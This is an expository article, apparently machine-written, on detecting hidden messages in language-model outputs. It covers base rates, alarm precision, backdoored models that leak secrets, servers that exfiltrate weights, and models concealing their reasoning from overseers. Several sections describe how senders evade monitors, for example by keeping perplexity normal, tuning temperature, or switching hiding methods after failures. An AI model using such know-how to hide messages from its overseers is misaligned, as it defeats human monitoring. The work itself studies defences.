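# Pooled steganalysis and base rates in monitoring many model outputs

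## Hidden messages in model outputs and the job of the monitor

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object, such as a photograph or a letter, so that nobody notices it. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but does not conceal that it exists. Steganalysis tests whether an object carries a hidden message, without having to read the message. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write enormous amounts of text, any of which could contain a hidden message. The monitor is the party or system that tests these outputs for hidden messages.

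A single output rarely contains enough evidence to reveal a hidden message, so pooled steganalysis combines the weak evidence from many outputs into one test. The test has to work when hidden messages are rare, perhaps one in 100,000 outputs. When they are this rare, even a small error rate on outputs without a hidden message produces many false alarms.

The usual introduction to the subject is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter goes through the warden, who allows the correspondence only while he can read all of it and it looks innocent. Because an encrypted letter would end the arrangement, the prisoners must write ordinary letters in which some feature of the wording carries the plan. One prisoner is the sender, the other is the receiver,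 and the warden is the monitor. The hidden data, measured in bits, is the payload. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, the 2006 paper that defined the pooled version of the problem, Ker has the warden try only to deduce that a message is there, without having to discover the plan.

Text can carry hidden bits wherever the writer has a free choice. If sender and receiver agree that "quick" means 0 and "fast" means 1, then "a quick reply" sends a 0 and "a fast reply" sends a 1, and neither phrase looks odd to anyone else. Three such choices carry three bits, enough to pick out one of eight prearranged messages. A warden can interfere by changing the wording. In one twentieth-century case, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient's reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original word had carried a hidden message.

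If anything gives the sender away here, it is frequency. Say that a model left to itself writes "fast" in 30 per cent of these places, while a payload of random-looking bits calls for it in half of them. In a text with ten such places, "fast" will appear about five times if there is a message and about three times if there is none. But some 15 per cent of clean texts will contain it five times or more by chance, so the count in one text settles very little. Over 1,000 such places the expected counts are 500 and 300, with a standard deviation of only about 14 for the clean count, and the difference is unmistakable. (Had the model favoured neither word to begin with, the counts would agree and frequency would reveal nothing; some hiding methods achieve this for every choice the model makes.)

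The older way to hide a message is to swap words in a finished text. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) review 148 ways of hiding messages in text and describe a shift towards generating the text from scratch with a language model. The hidden message then guides the choice of each token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at one step. The sender no longer has to find suitable synonyms, and the text can hold a longer message.

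### Who the sender may be

In Simmons's story, the sender is the person who writes the messages. With a language model, any of several parties could be the sender, and what the monitor can do depends a good deal on which one it is.

A user may have a model write an innocent-looking text that hides a message to a friend. Most of the work that Yan and colleagues survey is about this case, in which two people share a model and a prompt and use the model only as a tool for hiding the message. If they run their own copy of the model, the company that made it never sees the text.

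An attacker may instead tamper with the model. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models to write secrets from their input into their answers. In the scenario they propose, the attacker publishes such a model as a tool for summaries or e-mail, a company runs it on confidential documents, and the attacker extracts the secrets from whatever the company sends or publishes. The person operating the model does not know that its answers contain secrets.

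Or the attacker may control the inference server, the machine that runs the model and returns its answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a server that smuggles out the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) a little in each response. The monitor has an unusual advantage because an honest response follows from the weights, the prompt and a random seed, so a trusted machine can rerun the computation and estimate how likely each token was. Small differences in hardware and software mean that even honest runs do not always match, so the check is still statistical. They estimate that the check would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

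Finally, the model itself may be the sender, for instance to keep its reasoning from an overseer. This case is the most awkward because the usual tests compare a suspect text with a sample of clean text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this is circular for reasoning traces (the working that a model writes out before it answers), because to collect clean traces, one must already know which traces hide something. A sample from another model is not a safe substitute, since normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods. They propose comparing how much a text helps an agent who can decode it with how much it helps one who cannot. A monitor that relies on statistics of the text alone is more reliable against a compromised server, where an honest copy of the model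 can supply clean text for comparison.

### What current models can do

Current models can hide short messages when told to, though often clumsily. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three small commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) an everyday task, a phrase of one to four words and a rule for hiding it. The models then tried to recover the phrases from their own responses, and succeeded for 4,821 of the 7,200. The success rate was 89 per cent for Gemini, 59 per cent for Claude and 53 per cent for GPT.

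A response can convey a phrase without concealing it. According to the counts that Tailor and colleagues give for each rule, 1,524 of the responses contained the phrase as a literal string of code characters, which any attentive reader would spot. They also had a monitor model rate how suspicious responses were, without giving it the phrase or the rule. In one group of Gemini's responses, the monitor rated the response with a message as more suspicious than a clean one in 98 per cent of pairs. In another group, which carried the message in a different feature of the text, it did so in 72 per cent. The two groups had partly different tasks, so the way the message was hidden may not account for the whole gap.

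Fine-tuning produces a more dependable sender. The abstract of *TrojanStego* reports that the models transmit 32-bit secrets with 87 per cent accuracy on held-out prompts. In the detailed results, however, that figure belongs to one model, a version of Llama 8B, sending new secrets on prompts from the training set. When the prompts were also new, that model transmitted the whole secret 56 per cent of the time. The claim that the outputs can evade human detection is also somewhat doubtful. Meier and colleagues asked three annotators to judge single outputs, and their majority verdict was right about 80 per cent of the time. Odd spelling and capital letters were common clues. However, the annotators knew that some outputs came from a tampered model, which an ordinary reader would not know.

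In all these experiments, a person told the model to hide messages or trained it to. Anwar and colleagues cite further work in which hiding arose when researchers trained models against an overseer. They also reproduce some strange wording from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model that may be encoded or harmless. This is weak evidence that models hide messages unprompted. There is much stronger evidence that people can get them to do it, and larger models than the three that Tailor and colleagues tested may well do it more skilfully.

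### Four outcomes of a test

A detector gives each output a score, with higher scores for more suspicious outputs. The monitor chooses a threshold and raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds it. The table shows the four possible outcomes. A stego output is one with a hidden message.

| | Stego output | Clean output |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | True alarm | False positive |
| Score at or below the threshold | Miss | Correct silence |

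The detection rate is the share of stego outputs that raise an alarm, which is true alarms divided by true alarms plus misses. The false-positive rate is the share of clean outputs (the right-hand column) that raise an alarm. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are stego (the left-hand column). It depends only on the traffic, so improving the detector doesn't change it.

Lowering the detection threshold catches more hidden messages but also disturbs more clean outputs. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, measured this tradeoff by hiding messages in model responses through synonym swaps and placing an automatic rewriter between sender and receiver. When the rewriter worked on every response, it prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages. When it worked only on responses flagged by a detector with a threshold set for few false positives, it prevented full recovery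 of 1. A more sensitive threshold gave better protection but also caused the system to alter 35 of 104 clean responses. Either result would be hard to accept in a service that handles millions of responses.

The study design sets the base rate in such experiments. Dimgba and Williams had three stego versions of every clean response, which they acknowledge does not represent natural traffic, and the annotators for *TrojanStego* saw 100 outputs of each kind. False-positive rates also need careful reading. Rinberg and colleagues give theirs as below 10⁻² in the abstract but as 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times smaller, in the introduction. If the rate applied to single outputs, a million clean ones would produce up to 10,000 false alarms by the abstract's figure and 100 by the introduction's.

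### An invented service

Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts and each receives 1,000 outputs a day, so the monitor checks ten million outputs daily. One account gets hidden messages in 100 of its 1,000 outputs, and all other outputs are clean. The monitor's scores for clean outputs follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and a hidden message raises the score by 1. With a threshold of 1, the monitor detects 50 per cent of outputs with hidden messages and wrongly flags 16 per cent of clean ones. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers these rates to 16 and 2.3 per cent.

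The base rate depends on what is counted: it is 1 in 100,000 among outputs, 1 in 10,000 among accounts, and 1 in 10 within the one account. The size of the shift is at least plausible, because a stego output here outscores a clean one in 76 per cent of random pairs, close to the 72 per cent that Tailor and colleagues found for the harder of their two groups. The example generously assumes that the monitor knows exactly how clean scores are distributed, which a real monitor has to measure.

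### Why the monitor looks at many outputs

Ker gave two reasons for testing objects in bulk. One is that in practice a monitor (the "warden") will have intercepted more than one message, and a sender will have more than one object to hide things in. His example is a criminal who spreads a secret thinly over the pictures on his hard disk. If the police seize the computer and run a good detector on every picture, they are bound to get some positives even if the owner is innocent. They can't tell which positives to believe, so they need a verdict on the whole collection.

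The other reason is reliability. Ker argued that a single object does not provide enough evidence to achieve a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, unless the hiding method is deeply flawed or the object is as large as a film. His own measurements support this. When he tested a well-known detector on pictures filled to capacity with hidden data, a threshold that caught half of them still raised a false alarm on about 1 clean picture in 5,000.

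Detection is harder in the invented service because the messages are fainter. To hold the false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000, the monitor must set the threshold at about 4.26, and only about 1 stego output in 1,800 scores that high. At 100 stego outputs a day, the monitor would catch one roughly every eighteen days. The other 1,799 or so each push the scores up slightly, and a pooled test can use these small increases, which a test of single outputs discards.

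Ker used images to test several rules for combining scores. Most of those who developed the theory of pooling after him also used images, which limits how far their numbers can be relied on for text. Ker chose 14,000 photographs of identical size and similar character, whereas model responses differ in length, subject and how much room they leave for a message. Of the 160 clean responses Dimgba and Williams started with, only 104 could be used with all three hiding methods they tried. The mathematics of combining weak evidence applies to scores from any source that meet its assumptions, but few people have checked whether scores for text do.

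Many detectors exist for single texts. Yan and colleagues count 60 methods of text steganalysis, though they call those based on large language models recent and relatively underexplored. Fewer methods directly test a language model's output stream by gathering evidence over many tokens or responses. They include the server check of Rinberg and colleagues. *STEALTH* (2026), which is mainly about a hiding method, includes a test that reduces a whole corpus of model-written comments to one number. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses how to test for stolen weights while the outputs are still arriving. The oldest of these three papers dates from November 2025.

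## What an alarm is worth when hidden messages are rare

Testers measure a detector's detection rate and false-positive rate when they already know which outputs contain hidden messages. Someone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the output contains one. This probability is the alarm precision, the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the base rate as well as the detector, and a low base rate can make even a good detector's alarms almost worthless.

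### Counting true and false alarms

In the invented service, 100 of the day's ten million outputs contain hidden messages. Suppose the monitor accepts a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which puts the threshold at about 2.33. A hidden message raises the score by 1, so a stego output crosses the threshold when chance adds at least another 1.33, which happens 9.2 per cent of the time. An average day then looks like this:

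| | Stego | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Alarms | 9 | 99,999 | 100,008 |

Only about one alarm in 11,000 is true.

To get a general formula, let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. A share b × d of all outputs are stego and raise an alarm, while a share (1 − b) × f are clean and raise one anyway. So

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

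This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given a message (d) into the probability of a message given an alarm (the precision). Ignoring the base rate b is called the base-rate fallacy, and it leads people to assume that if a detector is rarely wrong, its alarms are rarely wrong too.

The formula is easier to use as odds. The ratio of true to false alarms is b/(1 − b) multiplied by d/f. Before any alarm, the odds that a given output is stego are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by d/f, which is 9.2 here, raising them to about 1 to 10,800. The alarm is good evidence, but the initial odds were so low that the output is still very unlikely to be stego.

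Catching more stego outputs would not be enough to make alarms reliable. If the detector caught all 100 stego outputs at the same false-positive rate, one alarm in 1,000 would be true. For half the alarms to be true, a detector that misses nothing could raise only 100 false alarms on the 9,999,900 clean outputs, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. In general, for half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, and lower still if the detector misses some stego outputs.

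Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more hidden messages. At a threshold of 4.26, the false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000, but the detector catches so few hidden messages that only one alarm in about 1,800 is true. Half the alarms would be true at a threshold of about 11.9, but the average wait for a true alarm would far exceed the age of the universe. No real scores follow a normal curve that far out, so this figure only illustrates how impractical such a threshold would be. With a shift of 1, no usable threshold makes an alarm on a single output trustworthy.

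The same detector and threshold of 2.33 work much better inside the one account that receives the messages. The base rate there is 1 in 10, and the detector raises about nine true alarms and nine false ones. If a monitor already has reason to suspect this account, an alarm is several thousand times more likely to be correct.

### Axelsson's argument

People who build intrusion detectors, which search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in, face the same difficulty. Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem to it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and compared the result with published tests in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

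Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions are attempted each day, and each affects ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 then produces about one false alarm a day, and if the detector catches both intrusions, 66 per cent of alarms are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 per cent, 58 per cent are true. But a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so at most about 2 per cent of alarms are true. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarm at that point.

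He therefore set the requirement at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower. In the three evaluations he reviewed, the best few detectors came close to this, but several had rates between ten and 1,000 times too high, so that between 15 per cent and 0.15 per cent of their alarms would be true. He had reservations about the largest evaluation, in which detection rates fell sharply when the organisers introduced new kinds of attack, but false alarms did not increase. He suspected that false alarms had not increased because the harmless traffic had stayed the same, so the evaluation had not tested how the detectors would react to unfamiliar but innocent activity. In 1999 he had doubted that even the most dependable kind of detector could meet the requirement, but in 2000 he left the question open.

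The formula applies unchanged to model outputs, because it doesn't depend on whether the alarms concern log records, pictures or text. Axelsson's numbers are harder to apply. He acknowledged that his base rate was subjective, and his installation is small. A false-positive rate that produces one false alarm a day there would produce 100 a day at the invented service. He thought a site's one security officer could handle only a few alarms, so a large service would need an even lower false-positive rate or a larger staff.

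Axelsson assumed that an intrusion affects every record in its event, so the base rate is the same for records and events. This doesn't hold for outputs and accounts in the invented service. The base rate is ten times higher among accounts than among outputs, but nine-tenths of the outputs in the one guilty account are clean and dilute the evidence. Axelsson considered the choice of unit an open problem and recommended different units for different kinds of intrusion and detector.

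A false alarm may also take more work to dismiss for model outputs than for break-ins. An investigator who suspects a break-in can look for altered files or a stolen password. But a text with a hidden message may look normal however long a reviewer studies it, and without the sender's key or method there may be no way to prove that the alarm was false.

### Why test results hide the problem

Experimenters usually test a detector on roughly equal numbers of stego and clean outputs, because a realistic mixture would need 100,000 outputs for every message. Suppose a hidden message raised the score by 3 instead of the 1 in the invented service. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, this much better detector would catch 75 per cent of stego outputs. In a balanced test of 1,000 stego and 1,000 clean outputs, it would raise 750 true alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision would be 99 per cent.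 In the service, the same detector would raise 75 true alarms and 100,000 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 1,300 would be true.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading in another way. The better detector's accuracy is 87 per cent in the balanced test and 99 per cent in the service, where nearly everything is clean. But a detector that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.999 per cent in the service.

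Many papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random stego output scores higher than a random clean one. The better detector has an AUROC of 0.98. The base rate does not affect AUROC, because the curve treats stego and clean outputs separately. This makes AUROC useful for comparing detectors from different tests, but it also means that AUROC does not measure precision. Most of the area comes from false-positive rates that no large service could accept. Only rates up to 1 in 100,000 matter to the invented service, and that part of the curve is too narrow to see on an ordinary plot.

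Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that readers tend to misjudge ROC curves when negatives greatly outnumber positives, and they favour plotting precision against the detection rate (also called recall). McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally the better measure for comparing models when positives are rare. They show that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. The two papers don't conflict, because the first is about reading a plot and the second is about ranking models by a single number. A monitor works at one threshold, so the area under either curve helps little in judging its alarms.

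A precision-recall plot doesn't correct for an unrealistic test set either. If half the test outputs are stego, the plot shows the precision for a service in which half the outputs are stego. Dimgba and Williams used three stego versions of every clean response, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a precision of 75 per cent. The remedy is to put the detection rate and the false-positive rate at the intended threshold into the formula with a realistic base rate. This works only if the test contained enough clean outputs to measure the false-positive rate. A test with 1,000 clean outputs cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, because the detector will probably raise no false alarms in either case.

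### Two million pictures from eBay

*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) describes the best-known large search for hidden messages. After newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites, Provos and Honeyman downloaded more than two million images from eBay auctions. Their detector, Stegdetect, looked for traces of JSteg, JPHide and OutGuess, three popular programs for hiding messages in images. Encrypted bits contain about as many ones as zeros, so writing them into an image file tends to even out the frequencies of neighbouring values.

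They first tried the detector on about 1,500 photographs from a digital camera, and it raised no false alarms. It missed about 2 per cent of images with messages from JSteg, between 15 and 60 per cent of those from JPHide and about 60 per cent of those from an old version of OutGuess. On the eBay images it raised about 17,000 alarms, 15,000 of them for JPHide. (Provos and Honeyman also give the share of flagged images as over 1 per cent, although 17,000 out of two million is 0.85 per cent.)

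To check the alarms, the researchers tried to guess the passwords. The hiding programs scramble a message with a password and store a short header that includes its length, so a correct guess produces a header that makes sense. A cluster of sixty computers tried about 200,000 words a second on the images flagged for JPHide. To test the attack, the researchers added images with known passwords to each batch, and it opened them. It found no genuine message in any of the 15,000 flagged images. They couldn't resolve the OutGuess alarms because that program's header contains too little information to confirm a guess.

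Provos and Honeyman concluded that most of the alarms were probably false, and cited Axelsson's argument. They noticed that drawings and pictures with plain backgrounds tended to set off the detector, and that many web images were of much lower quality than the camera photographs. Chance can't explain the difference between the first trial and the web results. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of camera photographs, the probability of no false alarms in 1,500 would be less than one in a million. The false-positive rate was higher on web images, and the trial had measured it on camera photographs. Testing a text monitor on one model's answers to one kind of question could give a misleading false-positive rate in the same way.

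They thought they had most likely found nothing because there was no significant use of steganography on the internet. Even if most senders chose strong passwords, some would have chosen weak ones, since nearly 25 per cent of passwords had been guessed in an earlier study. As a rough estimate, if one eBay image in 100,000 had contained a JPHide message, there would have been 20 of them, and the detector would have flagged between 8 and 17. With a quarter of the passwords open to guessing, the attack should have recovered between two and four messages. The chance of recovering none would have been between 1 and 12 per cent. On these assumptions, finding nothing practically rules out a base rate of 1 in 10,000, but it was the likely result at 1 in a million. The search therefore sets only a rough upper limit on the base rate for JPHide.

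The researchers then scanned one million images from USENET, an older system of discussion groups. According to LinuxSecurity's *Investigation of USENET Images for Steganography Detection Techniques*, about 20,000 of these looked suspicious, more than twice the share on eBay. The researchers found no hidden message there either.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Other estimates from the time varied widely. In a mailing-list post, *Maybe no stego on eBay afterall*, Wayner (2002) reproduces press remarks by Chet Hosmer, who had also been searching eBay. Hosmer thought that about one picture in 100,000 looked suspicious and that one in 15 to 20 million contained a message. Wayner also mentions a figure of 0.6 per cent, roughly 100,000 times Hosmer's estimate for real messages, and complains that nobody had given any examples. This is weak evidence for any base rate, but Hosmer's figures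 imply that only one suspicious picture in 150 to 200 contained a message. There is even less evidence for model outputs, because in the experiments described so far the researchers produced the stego outputs themselves.

Counting alarms won't reveal the base rate either. In the invented service, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the hidden messages raise the expected number of alarms from 100,000 to 100,008 a day, but the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 315. The extra alarms would take about sixteen years to add up to two standard deviations of the total count. Even then, whoever is monitoring would need to know the false-positive rate almost perfectly.

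A monitor can calculate the precision over a range of base rates. The table compares the detector in the invented service with two better ones.

| Base rate | Catches 9%, false-positive rate 1% | Catches 75%, false-positive rate 1% | Catches 75%, false-positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 43% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 130 | 88% |
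| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 108,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 7% |

While precision is low, an error in the assumed base rate produces an almost equal proportional error in the precision. If messages are ten times rarer than the monitor assumed, true alarms are also ten times rarer. The ranking of the detectors does not change, because the ratio d/f does not depend on the base rate. A monitor can therefore choose the detector whose alarms are most likely to be true without knowing how common messages are. It can also calculate how common they would have to be for half the alarms to be true. For the three detectors, the answers are about 1 in 10, 1 in 76 and 1 in 75,000. Anyone who considers 1 in 10 absurd for their service can reject the first detector for judging single outputs without a better estimate of the base rate.

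Whether a low precision is acceptable depends on how much harm false alarms and missed messages do. Provos and Honeyman preferred a detector that missed many messages to one that raised many false alarms, because they had to attack every flagged image. A monitor can tolerate thousands of false alarms for each message it stops if each one only causes a computer to reword a harmless sentence, but even a few may be too many if each one leads to a suspended account.

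Suppose that missing a stego output is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 2.33, the monitor catches about 9.2 stego outputs a day, which outweighs 92,000 false alarms, but it raises 100,000, so it would be better to switch the detector off. At a threshold of 2.8, it catches only 3.6 a day, which outweighs 36,000 false alarms, and it raises about 26,000. This is the best threshold for this weighting. Each score s multiplies the odds that an output is stego by e^(s − ½), and at 2.8 the odds reach 1 to 10,000, where ignoring an output is as bad on average as flagging it.

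This gain depends heavily on the base rate. If the true rate is 1 in a million, the same threshold still produces 26,000 false alarms, but its benefit is equivalent to avoiding only 3,600, so a tenfold error in the base rate can make a useful monitor not worth running. It is also hard to estimate the harm of missing a single output. One response from a server that is leaking a model's weights reveals very little, and the serious harm comes from failing to notice the server over many days.

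## Scoring a single output

How well a score separates stego outputs from clean ones depends on what the monitor can see. A company that checks e-mails written with someone else's model has only the text, while a company that runs the model can also keep the prompt and random seed and use them to repeat the computation and check each token. Researchers have tested scores for both situations on text, so there is no need to extrapolate from results on images.

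### Clues in the text

The simplest check is a scan for invisible characters. Unicode includes several characters of zero width. A sender can use one for 0 and another for 1, and place a whole message before the final full stop without changing how the text looks. A program can find these characters immediately and delete them. But some have ordinary uses (Persian spelling relies on one), so a monitor that handles many languages can't treat every one as a sign of a hidden message.

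Detecting messages hidden in word choice requires a statistical score. The monitor can run the text through a reference model and record the probability p that the model gives each token. The surprise of a token is −log₂ p, so a token with probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,000 as about 10. A hiding method that makes the model choose less probable tokens raises the average surprise. Many papers report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of this average. An average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, equivalent to picking each token from eight equally likely ones.

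A careful sender can keep the average surprise normal. Rinberg and colleagues note that the sender can do this by changing only words that leave the perplexity of the whole text low. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, fooled such a detector in a related setting, where a server ran a less precise copy of a model than it was supposed to. They adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, until the average surprise matched that of a server running the correct model. The detector then did hardly better than chance, even though it used the correct model to calculate the probabilities.

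A monitor can also compare a text's scores under two reference models. An unusual subject should lower the text's probability under both models, so taking the difference between the scores removes some of the variation due to the subject. Some detectors use this method to tell machine-written text from human writing, but a monitor may have to tell apart two texts by the same model.

Instead of choosing the clues by hand, one can train a classifier on examples of clean and stego text, which has worked well in the laboratory. *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) collects results for detectors tested on tweets, film reviews and news, with accuracies from 74 to 99 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to current models because the stego texts came from two hiding methods, from 2017 and 2019, that used much weaker language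 models and hid one to three bits in every word. A sender who hides two bits in a whole paragraph leaves far less to find. Classifiers also tend to lose accuracy on kinds of text that were missing from their training, a problem that several papers in the review try to reduce.

Claims that a new hiding method escapes detection deserve similar caution. According to Yan and colleagues, the five detectors that developers of hiding methods use most often all date from 2019 or 2020.

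### A test with three hiding methods

Dimgba and Williams combined most of these clues in one detector and tested it on three hiding methods of very different strength. They used two open models of about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, to write responses of about 64 or 256 tokens on ten topics. For each of 104 clean responses, they made one stego version with each method and confirmed that the receiver could read every message.

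Rank encoding hides one bit in every token. At each step, a secret key determines whether the model's most likely or second most likely token stands for the next bit. So the text uses the second most likely token about half the time, even where the most likely one had a probability near 1. Synonym encoding changes a few words in the finished response, such as "start" to "begin", and carries between one and four bits. One 67-token response held 67 bits with rank encoding and 2 bits with synonym encoding. The third method inserts invisible characters that carry eight bits.

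The detector calculates 17 features of each text. Five come from each of two small reference models: the average log-probability of the tokens, the perplexity, how much the log-probabilities vary between tokens, how much their average varies between sentences, and the share of very unlikely tokens. Five more measure how far the two models disagree. The last two measure whether the response answers the prompt and how closely it resembles a paraphrase of itself. Logistic regression weights the features and combines them into one score. Dimgba and Williams always tested on topics absent from the training set. A separate scanner checks for invisible characters.

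The AUROC was 0.99 for rank encoding and 0.73 for synonyms, while the scanner found every invisible message. Nearly all the success with changed wording came from the ten features based on token probabilities. Those features alone reached an AUROC of 0.891 over all the stego texts, and adding the other seven raised it only to 0.897. A separate classifier trained for synonyms did little better, with an AUROC of 0.74. The rank-encoded texts were rather crude (one printed in the paper contains "calenders", "schedulING" and "pro Crastination"), so a more skilful method of hiding as many bits might be much harder to detect.

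At a strict threshold, chosen to target a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector flagged 51 of the 104 rank messages, 1 of the 104 synonym messages and 1 of the 104 clean responses. An alarm was therefore good evidence of rank encoding, because it was about 50 times as likely for a rank message as for a clean response. It was no evidence of synonym encoding, because the detector flagged synonym messages and clean responses equally often, even though its AUROC of 0.73 for synonym encoding suggests a weak but useful detector.

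Suppose that the invented service used this detector and threshold, and that all of its 100 daily messages were rank-encoded. The monitor would raise about 50 true alarms and 96,000 false ones a day. If the sender used synonyms, there would be one true alarm among the 96,000. (The 96,000 is a rough figure, since it rests on a single false alarm in 104 responses.)

### Rewriting instead of detecting

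A monitor that can alter outputs can also destroy hidden messages by rewording them. Dimgba and Williams used a small model to paraphrase texts and a program to delete invisible characters. The table shows how many of 104 messages of each kind they stopped, meaning that the intended receiver could no longer recover the whole message.

| Texts treated | Rank messages stopped | Synonym messages stopped | Invisible messages stopped | Clean responses altered |
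|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 104 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Flagged at a looser threshold | 104 | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| Flagged at the strict threshold | 51 | 1 | 104 | 1 |

The rewriter was equally good in all three rows. It stopped only one synonym message at the strict threshold because the detector passed the other 103 on unchanged, so a better rewriter would not have stopped them.

The looser threshold is hard to recommend for real traffic. Dimgba and Williams chose it to maximise F1, which combines precision with the detection rate, on a set in which three out of four texts contained hidden messages. The detector scored 0.89 on that set, but flagging every text would have scored 0.86. At this threshold, the monitor in the invented service would alter about 3.4 million clean outputs a day.

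Rewriting every response avoids the base-rate problem because there are no alarms, so it doesn't matter how rare the hidden messages are. However, every honest user then receives a reworded answer. In a follow-up experiment, the clean responses that were rewritten had an average similarity to the originals of 0.96, where 1 means identical, but the same model did the rewriting and measured the similarity. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriter dropped advice about balancing work and personal life and added a remark about feeling overwhelmed. Such changes hardly matter in tips for students, but they could matter a great deal in a contract or a computer program. Dimgba and Williams did not check whether rewriting preserved facts or code.

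Rewriting also doesn't show who was sending messages. The test counted a message as stopped when one particular decoder failed to recover all of it, so a receiver using a more robust code might still have recovered part of it. Choosing new wording at random worked no better than always choosing the most likely wording. It left the synonym message intact in 10 of 312 rewrites.

The follow-up also let the sender adapt. Over four rounds, with 48 responses and a detector set for high sensitivity, one sender repeated the same method while another switched between rank and synonym encoding after every failure. In the last round the first sender delivered 6 of 48 messages and the second 12. All the successes were synonym messages. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the detector had already seen most of these texts in training, so the result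 is only suggestive. It is still what one would expect, because a sender who learns from failures will end up with whichever method the detector handles worst. For this detector, the average over all three methods is a poor measure of how well it handles that method.

### Replaying the generation

A company that runs the model can do much better if it records the seed, the number a program uses to generate the random numbers for a response. The same seed always gives the same random numbers, so the model, settings, prompt and seed together determine every token.

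Suppose the next word describes a reply, and the model gives "quick" a probability of 0.5, "fast" 0.3 and "prompt" 0.2. One common procedure lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so "quick" covers 0 to 0.5, "fast" 0.5 to 0.8 and "prompt" 0.8 to 1. The program then computes a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and picks the word whose range contains it. If the number is 0.62, the program picks "fast", and anyone who repeats the computation should get "fast" too. If the server sent "quick" instead, something other than the seed decided the word.

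Honest servers produce some mismatches too. Computers round the results when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If rounding moves the end of the stretch for "quick" from 0.5 to 0.4998 on one machine, a draw of 0.4999 produces "fast" on that machine and "quick" on another. A draw of 0.62 gives "fast" on both. Harmless mismatches therefore occur where the draw falls very close to a boundary.

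One changed token alters the context for every token after it, so a response regenerated with the same seed could soon differ completely from the original. The verifier avoids this by running the prompt and the finished response through the model together. At each position, it computes which token the seed gives after the tokens the server actually sent. Because those tokens are already known, this takes a single pass and is three to ten times as fast as generating the text token by token.

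In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Rinberg and colleagues also sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 per cent of the points reached, all responses that were identical up to then continued with the same token. When they ran a Llama model on their own equipment, the figure was 99.8 per cent.

### From mismatches to a score

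Counting mismatches treats a near tie the same as a flagrant substitution. Karvonen and colleagues' score, Token-DiFR, measures the size of each mismatch. It is designed for the way vLLM, a widely used program for running models, chooses tokens. vLLM starts from the model's logits, the raw numbers that it would otherwise convert into probabilities. For every possible token, it computes a random number from the seed, multiplies that number by the temperature and adds the result to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. This procedure selects each token with the right probability if the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

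Logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 correspond to the probabilities of "quick", "fast" and "prompt" above. With a temperature of 1 and random numbers of 0.3, 1.0 and −0.2, the totals are 2.3, 2.5 and 0.9, so the seed prescribes "fast". The score is the gap between the highest total and the total of the word that the server sent:

score = (highest total) − (total of the token sent).

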